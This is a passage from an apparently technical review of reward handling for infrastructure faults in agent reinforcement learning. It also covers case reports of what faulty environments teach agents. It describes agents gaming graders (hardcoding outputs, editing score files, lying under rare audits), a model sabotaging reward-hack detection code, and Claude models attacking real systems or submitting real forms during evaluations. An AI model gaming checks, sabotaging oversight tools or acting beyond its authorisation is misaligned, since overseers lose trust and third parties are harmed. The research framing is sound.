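- −1, if a fault in the infrastructure prevents a verdict and retrying doesn't help.

The −1 is a marker, not a penalty. Valid rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no real verdict can be confused with it.

The trainer then has to recognise the marker, because an ordinary GRPO calculation would treat −1 as a very bad score. iCoder's version first sets aside the attempts with the marker. If $V$ is the set of the $N$ valid attempts that remain in a group, their mean $\mu$, their standard deviation $s$ and the advantages are

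$$\mu = \frac{\sum_{j\in V} r_j}{N}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j\in V}(r_j-\mu)^2}{N-1}}, \qquad A_i = \begin{cases} (r_i-\mu)/(s+\epsilon) & \text{if attempt } i \text{ is valid} \\ 0 & \text{if it has the marker} \end{cases}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If fewer than two valid attempts remain, every advantage in the group is zero. The trainer also divides the loss by the number of valid attempts, so lost attempts don't dilute the update. This formula uses $N-1$ where the table above used $N$, so the worked group would get +0.80 and −1.07 instead of +0.87 and −1.15, with the same ratio between the two.

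The rule still gives a zero to anything without an explicit pass, unless the fault is on a fixed list of infrastructure errors. A new kind of server fault would therefore produce false negatives until someone adds it to the list. This seems reasonable, because in Egashira and colleagues' experiments systematic false positives did far more harm than systematic false negatives. It is less safe if the unlisted fault tends to occur when the agent does something useful, such as running a large test suite.

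iCoder's average pass rate on six validation sets rose from 45.8 to 54.3 percent between steps 20 and 160 of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues report no comparison run without masking, so the rise isn't evidence for the rule itself. The argument for masking here rests on the arithmetic and on the false verdicts that they found.

They also found a case where leaving data out gave a misleading result. A limit on prompt length removed only a few training tasks but silently removed more than two thirds of the tasks in one validation set, so the reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest prompts. Nothing had crashed, and every remaining verdict could have been correct.

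### The quarantine rule in *Explore More, Drift Less*

The AppWorld agents in *Explore More, Drift Less*, a paper from September 2026, write Python code that runs on shared servers. A server can crash because of their code or because of an unrelated fault. The paper's quarantine rule is meant to distinguish crashes the agents cause from those they don't.

An attempt scores zero if the agent wrote an infinite loop, used up its own memory allowance or damaged only its own copy of the environment. If the server software traces the problem to itself, the trainer excludes the attempt before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, as in the last row of the table above. Examples of such problems are a worker process that stops responding, damage that spreads from one attempt to another, and a worker that the operating system kills because a different attempt on the same machine was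 using too much memory.

After the repairs, task completion rose from about 47 percent to 73 or 74 percent. No single change to the learning method that the researchers tested had as large an effect. The largest was a 17.4-point drop from splitting each batch into two updates. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but it suggests that server reliability deserves as much attention as the algorithm.

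The experiment doesn't show that quarantine caused the gain, because the researchers also limited each worker's memory, restarted unhealthy workers, repaired workers after timeouts and isolated attempts from one another. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from fewer false zeros and how much from fewer lost attempts. They also didn't record how many attempts the quarantine rule excluded. They list the obvious test, training again with every quarantined attempt scored as a failure, as future work.

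The same paper uses a different rule in its software-repair runs. A crash, a timeout, a missing patch and a patch that can't be applied all receive −0.2, while a patch that fails its tests receives 0. This separates attempts that produced nothing to test from those that produced a wrong patch, but the published rule makes no exception for crashes the agent didn't cause. In the group of eight above, the crashed attempt would get an advantage of −1.28, compared with −0.90 for each wrong patch, so a server fault would be penalized more than a real mistake. The agent still improved from 31.3 to 47.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so such crashes either were rare or did limited damage.

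### Timeouts

Most teams agree on what to do when a container fails to start. They disagree much more about timeouts, which can result from a slow server, a lost agent or a hard task.

| System | Infrastructure failure | Attempt exceeds its limits |
|---|---|---|
| *Explore More, Drift Less*, AppWorld | Excluded before the group statistics | 0 if the agent caused it |
| *Explore More, Drift Less*, software repair | No separate rule for crashes | −0.2 for a timeout |
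| SWE-Master | Left out of the update | Patch graded, at half reward |
| Maco-RL, coding and terminal tasks | Excluded before the group statistics | Work graded, at 80 percent of the reward |
| Maco-RL, office tasks | Excluded before the group statistics | 0 |
| ClawGym II | Excluded before the group statistics | Attempt stopped, reward not specified |

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) stopped scoring timeouts as zero in *SWE-Master* because it penalized some correct solutions. Early in training, their 32-billion-parameter coding agent often kept writing and changing tests without submitting a patch, and about 20 percent of attempts ran out of time, turns or tokens. When the team graded the unfinished work, 24.3 percent of these attempts had already solved the task, so about one attempt in twenty overall had been wrongly scored zero.

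These zeros fell systematically on attempts in which the agent had a correct patch and kept checking it. The average reward declined, and training eventually collapsed. The team then made the system submit whatever patch existed at the deadline and gave half the normal reward if the patch passed. They report that this prevented the collapse.

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grades unfinished work in a similar way but deducts only 20 percent. It trains one model on code repair, terminal commands, office work and building new software features. Office tasks that time out still score zero, because they rarely need long sessions and an overrun often reflects repeated or invalid tool calls.

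The size of the deduction matters because training compares each attempt with others at the same task. Both SWE-Master and Maco-RL subtract the average reward of the other attempts and don't divide by a standard deviation. Suppose the eighth attempt in the earlier group has a correct patch but runs out of time, and the other seven average 0.57. The late patch gets an advantage of −0.57 if it scores zero, −0.07 at half reward and +0.23 at 80 percent. Half reward can still discourage a correct but slow attempt when most of the others succeed, although far less than a zero does.

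Grading the work at the deadline also makes it less important to know whether the agent or the environment caused a delay. If a slow disk delays a correct patch, the agent loses only part of the reward. If the agent wasted the time, it still has a reason to finish sooner. This works only if there is something to grade. If a slow server stops an attempt before the agent has written any code, the attempt will still fail its tests.

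Maco-RL also cuts the time limit on a coding or terminal task from 3,600 seconds to 2,400 once at least 80 percent of the attempts in the group have finished. An attempt on a slow machine can lose a third of its time because the others ran on faster ones. The system also discards unfinished attempts each time it sends new model weights to the servers, and it is more likely to discard long attempts than short ones.

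Both rules could teach the agent to hurry, but attempts grew longer in Zhang and colleagues' run with a newer model. Over about 200 updates, the average code-repair attempt went from 47 to 62 steps, and the average feature-development attempt from 77 to 111. Any pressure to hurry was evidently weaker than whatever made longer attempts useful.

Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train agents in *ClawGym II* through complete commercial or open-source agent programs whose inner workings the trainer can't see. They list timeouts among the failures unrelated to the model. They discard an attempt when the sandbox reports an explicit error, such as a failed start. Attempts that reach the time limit are stopped, but the paper doesn't specify how the trainer scores them. If the trainer grades them normally, a slow sandbox can still cause a false failure, but if it discards them, the agent isn't penalized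 for repeating steps without making progress.

There is a smaller uncertainty in SWE-Master's rule for failed containers. SWE-Master describes excluding them from "reward computation and policy updates", but its formulas give them a reward of zero and remove them only from the loss. The formula for the group average does not mask them out. If the zero stays in the average, the effect is larger than in the group of eight because SWE-Master makes only four attempts per task. With two correct attempts, one wrong and one lost to a failed container, the wrong attempt would get −0.67, whereas full exclusion would give it −1.

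### When the agent causes the crash

The main objection to masking is that the agent sometimes causes the crash. An agent that uses up the memory or deletes a system file has failed at its task, and if the attempt is excluded from training, the agent can't learn from that failure.

Suppose an agent can load a whole dataset into memory or process it in pieces, and loading it whole crashes the sandbox half the time.

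| | Loads everything | Works in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that crash | 50% | 0% |
| Success rate of the attempts that survive | 80% | 60% |
| Average reward if crashes score 0 | 40% | 60% |
| Average reward if the trainer excludes crashes | 80% | 60% |

If the agent's own memory use causes the crashes, a user would get a correct result from the first method only 40 percent of the time, yet excluding the crashes teaches the agent to prefer that method. In the earlier example of an agent that ran the full test suite, exclusion restored the right preference because the fault was an undersized training sandbox. The right treatment depends on whether the same action would also crash the systems on which people will later use the agent, which can't be determined from the numbers alone.

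Exclusion can also let the agent avoid a bad score by crashing the sandbox. Near the end of an attempt, an agent may be able to recognise that its patch is wrong. In the masked group of eight, submitting that patch brings an advantage of −1.15, while crashing brings 0. Each update therefore makes submitting a wrong patch less likely, and crashing more likely by comparison. If a crash scores the same as a failure, the agent can't avoid the bad score by crashing. This is an inference from the update rule, not an observation from these training runs.

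A rule in *ClawGym II* shows how easily a trainer can exclude real failures along with corrupted records. When the record of an attempt splits into too many branches, the trainer discards the attempt, because this usually means the model has entered repeated or failed generation. The rule is meant to keep corrupted records out of the update. But repetition is also agent behavior, and nothing in the update discourages it if the attempt is discarded.

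*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise for agents that search the web. Between 10 and 15 percent of their attempts exceed the limit on tokens or turns without giving a valid answer. The trainer includes these attempts in the group's mean and standard deviation but removes them from the loss, like the third treatment in the table of advantages. When an agent really did run out of turns, its zero is accurate, and counting it gives the successful attempts the credit they deserve for finishing. If a server crash ended the attempt, the same method would leave a false zero in the statistics. The method also leaves overruns unpunished, which Zeng and colleagues accept to make training more stable.

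### Why the cause is hard to establish

*Explore More, Drift Less* calls its method of assigning blame "a heuristic, not a proof". The agent runs arbitrary code within the same set of processes as the environment, and the researchers know of no way to separate agent faults from server faults exactly. If the server records a fault the agent caused as its own, the group loses a real failure and the agent looks better than it is. If a fault the server caused is recorded as the agent's, the agent gets a false zero.

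The cause of an out-of-memory crash can be unclear. When several attempts share a machine and it runs out of memory, the operating system may kill one attempt even though another was using most of the memory. Excluding the killed attempt from training makes sense because it didn't cause the shortage. But the same agent did cause it in the other attempt, which may still earn a full reward.

Separate memory limits prevent this, but they can penalize an agent for using memory that the task needs. The software-repair runs in *Explore More, Drift Less* allowed 6 gigabytes per attempt, less than some tasks in Yan and colleagues' audit needed. On tasks like those, an agent could exceed its limit by doing exactly what the task requires. The record would correctly show that the agent's program used too much memory, but the score of zero would still be misleading.

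The software between the model and its tools can also make a correct action look wrong. Song and colleagues found that some agent programs read a tool call while the model is still writing it, and occasionally cut off a correct call. Many trainers penalise malformed tool calls. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, immediately stop the attempt and apply a penalty. Such a rule would penalise the model for the program's mistake. ClawGym II avoids this problem by reading the call only after the model has finished writing.

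### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to prevent the agent from faking fault reports. iCoder's grader accepts a report of an infrastructure fault only if the fault is on the fixed list and the report arrives through a channel that the agent's program can't write to. An agent therefore can't avoid a zero by printing a convincing server error. It might still cause a real fault on the list, so Yang and colleagues also run each program in a temporary directory or a fresh process, with limited resources.

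These training systems protect against gray failure by checking the grader as well as the server. When the grading service starts, it records digital fingerprints of its own code and of the trusted task files. If a file later changes or a component is missing, the service marks the result as unverified. Checking only whether the service was running would miss these problems. The fingerprints can't reveal mistakes that were already in the tests when the service started.

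Retrying is another safeguard, but its effect depends on what the trainer repeats. iCoder's trainer can grade the same program again, which doesn't change what the agent wrote. Restarting the whole attempt creates new work and, judging by Zhou and colleagues' experiments, can tilt the data towards short attempts. Belayer avoids most of this by resuming from a recent saved copy. If a program still gets no verdict after several retries, a team could run a known correct solution on the same machine. If that fails too, the machine is probably at fault.

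ClawGym II also waits before it collects the record of an attempt, because the agent programs may still be retrying requests in the background after reporting that they have finished. The trainer checks several times, up to a time limit, that the number of records has stopped growing and that none is pending. Without this wait, the trainer could receive an incomplete record of the attempt with a normal reward.

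When faults are common, stopping training is safer than continuing to exclude attempts. iCoder's instructions require a halt when too large a share of attempts has no verdict. Otherwise, masking can hide the problem. If the grader for one type of task stops working, the trainer drops all those attempts and continues on the rest, and the average reward may look normal while the agent learns nothing about the missing type. Gou and Lu's step ledger would show whether the trainer had replaced a missing reward with a zero, but not who caused a crash.

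A count of exclusions also limits how wrong the blame can be. If a share $e$ of attempts is missing and the rest succeed at a rate $s$, the success rate over all attempts must lie between

$$(1-e)\,s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-e)\,s+e$$

The lower value assumes that every missing attempt would have failed, and the upper value that every one would have succeeded. If 10 percent of attempts are missing and 60 percent of the rest succeeded, the range is 54 to 64 percent. With 2 percent missing, it is 58.8 to 60.8 percent, so mistakes about individual crashes can hardly change the overall result. They can still matter for one type of task or way of working, so a team needs to count missing attempts for each of these as well as for the whole run.

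Maco-RL provides a partial count of this kind. Before training, Zhang and colleagues tried every new coding and terminal task eight times and removed those that couldn't complete the check because of execution errors. This step removed 114 of the first 4,886 code-repair tasks (2.3 percent), 7 of 3,020 in a later collection, and none of the 11,402 terminal tasks. The count covers only whole tasks removed before training, and attempts lost during training may follow a different pattern.

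## Case reports: what faulty environments taught agents

An agent that has learned something untrue from a faulty environment should still act on it after someone repairs the fault. Few published cases include this test. Usually someone reads training transcripts, finds a fault and an odd habit, and concludes that the fault caused the habit. This is often a reasonable guess, but guesses about what a model believes can be wrong even when the model states the belief in writing, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in 2026 when it re-examined its own incidents.

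### A test for a false belief

"Belief" here is shorthand for a pattern of behavior. An agent has a false belief about its environment when it acts in a way that would be right if the faulty environment were the real world, and keeps acting that way after the fault is removed.

Suppose a fault makes some habit $b$ pay better than it should. To test for a false belief, a team trains one agent in the faulty environment $F$ and another, from the same starting model, in the repaired environment $R$. Both agents then work in $R$, and the team compares how often each shows the habit:

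$$B = P(b \mid \text{trained in } F,\ \text{tested in } R) - P(b \mid \text{trained in } R,\ \text{tested in } R)$$

The second agent is necessary because the model might have picked up the habit anyway. In the earlier example of a sandbox that crashes when the agent runs the full test suite, suppose the first agent still skips the tests in 90 percent of attempts after the repair, and the second skips them in 20 percent. Then $B$ is 70 percentage points. If skipping the tests lowers the success rate by 15 points, the false belief lowers the agent's overall success rate by about 10.5 points.

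The agent's behavior after it sees that the fault is gone also matters. An agent that tries a tool once, finds that it works and goes back to using it was only being cautious.

A low score can also mean that the agent lacks a skill. To check this, the team can instruct both agents to run the tests. If the first agent then does about as well as the second, it already had the skill but wasn't using it.

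Knowingly exploiting a loophole is a different case, because the agent correctly believes that the grader will accept the shortcut. Such an agent will probably stop when it can see that the loophole has closed, and it may behave differently when it expects someone to check. The coding agent that chased an injected memory error had a false belief only in a weaker sense, because the error report misled it within one attempt, before any update had changed its weights.

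In older cases, the question of whether an agent knew it was exploiting a fault hardly arose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes about evolved virtual creatures that moved by exploiting errors in simulated physics. Those creatures had no concept of a simulator or a loophole. Language models are trained on text about both, and they often write out reasons for their actions, which gives researchers more evidence to test, though that evidence can mislead them.

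### Habits that faulty tools and leftover data can teach

Auriel W, who has read thousands of trajectories over five years, lists faults that recur in many kinds of agent environments and what each one teaches agents. The last column below gives a possible way to check each lesson. Auriel W doesn't report any such checks, so the lessons are inferences from behaviour during training.

| Fault | Lesson, according to Auriel W | Possible test after the repair |
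|---|---|---|
| A customer database returns data several minutes old when it is busy | Avoid the sales pipeline and send routine emails | Does the agent return to the pipeline when the data are current? |
| A slow call returns a default value and no error | The action always succeeds at once | Does the agent retry when a call fails? |
| A reset leaves data from the previous episode | Rewards and penalties for things the agent didn't do | Does the agent do the work when it starts with a clean database? |
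| The practice software has a button that the real product lacks | Rely on the button | Does the agent find another way? |
| The practice software lacks a function that the real product has | The agent never discovers it | Does the agent use the function once it is available? |

The sales agent is the clearest example of learning to avoid something useful. It makes sensible decisions from the data it sees, but the data are out of date, so the grader penalises it. Routine emails probably depend less on the current state of the database, so sending them avoids most of these penalties. Load makes the database stale regardless of any one agent's choices, but the resulting errors mainly affect agents that use the pipeline, which makes the fault systematic. The fault may also be specific to training, where many agents query the same mock database at once.

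Jin and colleagues' search agents similarly stopped using a search engine that returned random passages. This is better evidence because the researchers chose the fault and could compare agents trained with different search engines. But it would show a false belief in the full sense only if the same agents kept avoiding search after getting a working engine.

A belief that a tool is useless can be very persistent, because an agent that has stopped using the tool no longer sees evidence that it works. Under GRPO, the agent can relearn the tool's value only from groups in which some attempts use it. If it still uses the tool in a share $e$ of its attempts, a group of eight contains at least one of them with probability

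$$1-(1-e)^8$$

That is 57 percent of groups when the agent uses the tool in one in ten attempts, 8 percent when it uses it in one in a hundred, and less than 1 percent at one in a thousand. If a team repairs the tool early in the run, the habit may disappear without further help, but the same repair late in the run might have almost no effect.

The belief that an action always succeeds is easier to correct, since the agent sees contrary evidence whenever the action returns an error. Training with silent defaults can still leave the agent unprepared for that error. Auriel W writes that such an agent never learns to retry. This could be a missing skill more than a false belief. A team could check by telling the agent in advance that calls sometimes fail. If it then retries competently, it had the skill and just didn't expect failures. The Amazon sandboxes that could report failed commands as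 successes might have taught the same false belief, but nobody has tested the agents for it.

Leftover data can reward an agent for doing nothing. Suppose an agent has to add a customer to a database, and in a share $c$ of attempts the record from an earlier attempt is still there. The grader checks only that the record exists and that the agent caused no errors. An idle agent passes in a share $c$ of attempts. An agent that does the work succeeds with probability $s$ if the database is clean, but gets an error if the record already exists. Doing nothing earns more when

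$$c > (1-c)\,s, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

If an agent can do a task 60 percent of the time, more than 37.5 percent of resets would have to fail before doing nothing became the better strategy. The threshold falls to about 9 percent for a task that it can do only 10 percent of the time. Hard tasks are therefore much more vulnerable to this fault. The example is hypothetical, and Auriel W doesn't describe a particular habit that an agent learned from leftover data.

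### When passing the check replaces finishing the task

Auriel W also describes a customer-support agent that earned its reward whenever a ticket changed from "open" to "resolved". The agent learned to mark tickets as resolved while customers still had their problems. A coding agent rewarded only for passing tests learned to write the expected outputs into its program.

The support agent might have learned, falsely, that a resolved ticket means a satisfied customer, or it might have learned, correctly, that marking tickets as resolved earns the reward. It behaves the same way during training in both cases. A team could find out which it learned by giving it a ticket already marked as resolved, along with a message from the customer saying that the problem remains. An agent with the false belief should treat the ticket's status as evidence that the customer is mistaken, while an agent knowingly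 exploiting the grader has no reason to.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments on learned exploits by a team under Pin-Yu Chen, who presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The team built four environments with deliberate flaws and trained several kinds of language models in them:

- Harmful and harmless requests differed in writing style. Models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested ordinary use.
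- Models answered questions and graded themselves, with occasional audits. When audits were rare, they claimed to be correct whether or not they were.
- The reward for a summary depended on how many words and phrases it shared with a reference. Capable models raised this score with summaries that were less useful and less coherent.
- Models submitted code in a file that also contained a score. They learned to change the score instead of solving the task.

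IBM Research distinguishes these flaws in the environment from a badly specified reward, though in three of the four cases the flaw is in how the environment measures success. In the first two environments, the models found the exploit by chance, and the reward then made it more common. In the summary task, the exploit earned rewards from the start.

Some simple arithmetic shows why rare audits teach dishonesty. Suppose that admitting a wrong answer earns 0, while falsely claiming success earns 1 without an audit and costs $k$ with one. If auditors check a share $a$ of answers, a false claim earns on average

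$$(1-a)-ak$$

This is positive whenever $a < 1/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 1, an agent gains on average by lying unless auditors check at least half of the answers. With a penalty of 4, they need to check at least a fifth. If an audit merely withholds the reward, so that $k=0$, they need to check every answer. These penalties are illustrations, not the ones the IBM team used.

The IBM team also tested the models on other exploits after training. Learning one exploit generally helped a model carry out another or discover it sooner. A narrow false belief is therefore an unlikely explanation, because believing that one check is reliable wouldn't help a model defeat a different one. The models seem to have learned something more general, such as looking for whatever the environment rewards. By contrast, the trigger words in Egashira and colleagues' experiments were tied to a single grader. The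 tasks in IBM's transfer tests also contained loopholes, so the tests don't show what the models would do in an environment without any.

Exploits also passed between models. When the team trained a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" that had learned to cheat, the student cheated more often. Repairing the faulty environment wouldn't help the student, since it had never trained there. IBM Research describes the direction of these effects but not their size. It recommends balanced training data, environments without hidden correlations and tests under varied conditions, but reports no experiment in which these measures removed an exploit a model had already learned.

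### Wider effects of learning to cheat

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested what else a model learns when it learns "reward hacking", which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the training used real coding environments from the development of Claude, whose graders had known weaknesses. The researchers first told the model about ways to exploit such graders, in its prompt or through specially written documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

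The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, which the training had never rewarded. In one test, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases. Here the researchers measured behaviour on new tasks, so the finding doesn't rest on training transcripts alone.

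Ordinary safety training in chat-style conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the model from cheating. A third method, inoculation prompting, included a statement in the training prompt that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

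With inoculation prompting, the grader still accepted the same bad programs and the model still learned to write them. Only the description of this behaviour changed, which suggests that much of the wider damage came from the model learning to do something it recognised as forbidden. If so, a faulty grader is more dangerous when the agent can tell it is cheating than when it believes its wrong answer is right.

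This might also explain why weak tests did so little damage in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where the models showed no sign of trying to exploit them. However, that study measured programming ability, not misbehaviour in general. Anthropic's researchers also gave their model information about exploits in advance, so their experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover exploits by itself and show the same effects.

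Inoculation also leaves the team with a model that exploits graders almost every time. Inoculation could be useful while someone repairs the environment, but it doesn't replace the repair.

### When models say that the real world is a simulation

The most thorough test of a model's stated belief comes from evaluations, not training. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises from one outside supplier. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The fault was unusual because the models' actions had real effects that they weren't supposed to have.

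In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The models had written this many times in their reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in its September assessment, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The new analysis used resampling. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and observed whether it acted differently. If the model considers an attack acceptable because it believes the systems are simulated, evidence that they are real should stop the attack.

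Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, was more likely to mention possible harm when there were stronger signs that the network was real, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence that the network was real was unambiguous. During the upload incident, it had sometimes noted in its reasoning that the next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

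The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the incident, without the preceding transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often while it was pursuing the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The belief that the system wasn't real had some effect, since clear proof to the contrary stopped the attack, but it doesn't explain the behaviour by itself.

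Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An agent that genuinely believed the company was part of the exercise should respond this way, although Opus 4.7 almost never checked that belief during the incident.

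A third model, built for internal research, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped the attack. In most resampled runs, however, it continued, so its good behaviour in the original transcript may have been luck.

These incidents don't show that faulty training environments taught the models to mistake reality for a simulation. Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Earlier training or the sheer number of simulated tasks could still have led the models to expect a simulation. The resampling tests didn't examine this possibility.

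Training on more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a new test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. An accurate belief or a convenient excuse could produce the same statement and action, so the simulation doesn't establish which one explains the newer models' behavior.

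Other safeguards stop the action without correcting the belief. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or an aggressive attempt to leave a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to the September assessment, a separate monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

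### The October 2026 report on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious incidents. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to obtain data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effects.

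Anthropic does not explain the form submissions as a model mistaking a real website for a simulated one, though they can look like further examples of that. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Anthropic said that Claude seemed to be producing example content, as quoted in *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026). That explanation is compatible with the model knowing that the site was real and paying too little attention to what would happen to the text.

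The instructions were also incomplete. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not sending forms in general. The model may have misjudged what counts as destructive, without any false belief about the website.

In another test, Claude had to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times it submitted them by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. Of the reported explanations, this is the closest to a false belief about an environment, though the belief is about what a button does, not whether the website is real. Claude could have learned to expect a confirmation page from practice forms that always include one, or from ordinary websites, many of which do too. Anthropic hasn't traced the mistake to either.

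A controlled test could separate a false expectation from a failure to follow instructions. The same model would fill in copies of the form in a sandbox, and half would have a note next to the button that clicking it submits the form immediately. If the model stops on the copies with the note but submits the others, it misunderstood what the button did. If it submits both equally often, the false expectation probably wasn't the cause.

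Of the cases that may trace to a broken environment, a set of visa applications is the clearest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that models submitted one application to the US State Department in May 2026 and 19 in August. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the model had been working on a practice version of a form and went to the live website when the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. EconoTimes doesn't mention a practice page, so the evidence for this detail is weaker than the evidence for the applications.

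If Cross's account is right, the fault was an ordinary crash or omission, and the model responded by finding an equivalent route to its goal, as *Bench2Robust* trains agents to do. In a sealed training environment, every such route is safe. A model could learn from this that any working route is allowed, which is false on the open internet and could have serious consequences there. But the model might equally have understood that the site was live and carried on anyway. Anthropic attributes the false tip to "persistence", a tendency to keep trying to finish the task, and plans to change training to reduce it.

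These cases occurred in evaluations and internal use, so they don't show what a training environment taught. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works reliably. It is also searching transcripts from reinforcement-learning environments in which Claude had internet access. An incident in one of those environments could have affected an outside website and, if the trainer rewarded the attempt, the model's weights too.

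## Chaos-engineering tests of trained agents

If a practice page really failed to load before a Claude model turned to the live visa website, breaking the page on purpose and watching what the agent did could have revealed that response in advance. Engineers who run large web services have long tested their systems this way, a method called chaos engineering. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes it as injecting faults into a production system and observing the effects to learn how resilient the system is. Its example is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones automatically.

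A chaos experiment of the kind Netflix developed starts with a measure of normal operation, such as how many videos start playing each second. Engineers then inject a realistic fault, such as the loss of a server. They limit the harm by exposing only a small share of users and stopping if things go badly. They also keep a comparable group of users unexposed as a control, because the measure also rises and falls for other reasons.

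The control matters even more with agents because their behaviour varies from run to run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Researchers mostly use simulated databases and services, which makes harm easier to limit but also makes the tests less realistic than experiments on a live system.

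*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) points out that standard chaos tools check whether a system withstands a fault, not how an agent responds to it. If a server goes down and its replacement starts within seconds, the infrastructure passes the test, even though an agent that was using the server may have told a customer that an order failed when it had gone through.

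### How far faults lower an agent's score

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents built on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the final state of the database, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight. The study had 1,280 episodes, and in the faulty ones about 15 to 20 percent of tool calls went wrong.

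Agents completed 79 of 80 episodes with timeouts, 78 of 80 with partial responses and 75 of 80 with rate limits, where a service refuses requests because it has received too many. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but chance could easily produce a gap of four episodes. The fault mixture also included stale data, which Gupta did not test alone.

The losses were far larger in a study of agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects. Explicit errors made up 71 percent of the mix, wrong or malformed content 19 percent, and delays or missing responses 10 percent. Silent faults are probably more common in practice than in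 this mix, because people mostly report faults they notice.

The study tested two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion parameters) in each of three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 in the 450 runs with the fault mix. The larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, hence the subtitle "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". However, the estimate of the difference is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either model.

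The persistence of the faults explains much of the difference from Gupta's results. In the MCP study, 91 percent of the faults were permanent, and a permanent fault affected every later call to any tool. An agent that drew a permanent error therefore had no working tools left. Even a much better model can't look up a live price through a tool that returns only errors, so larger models had little chance to do better.

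The scoring also affected the result. A language model graded the answers and gave 0 on every measure to an agent that admitted it couldn't reach its map tool and offered to try another way. Another agent lost access to its conference database, answered from memory and scored 9.4 for the task. Using these scores as rewards would penalise the agent that reported the fault and reward the one that worked around it.

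AgentChaos, also from 2026, alters the responses that an agent receives from the language model itself instead of those from its tools. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by up to 50 points. A corrupted model response can change the agent's own plan, so this figure is not comparable with the effect of a faulty tool.

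### Explicit errors and plausible wrong content

Kraishan's experiment gives the most direct comparison of loud and silent faults. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials. Each faulty trial had a single fault. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the tool call succeeded but returned a wrong result, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

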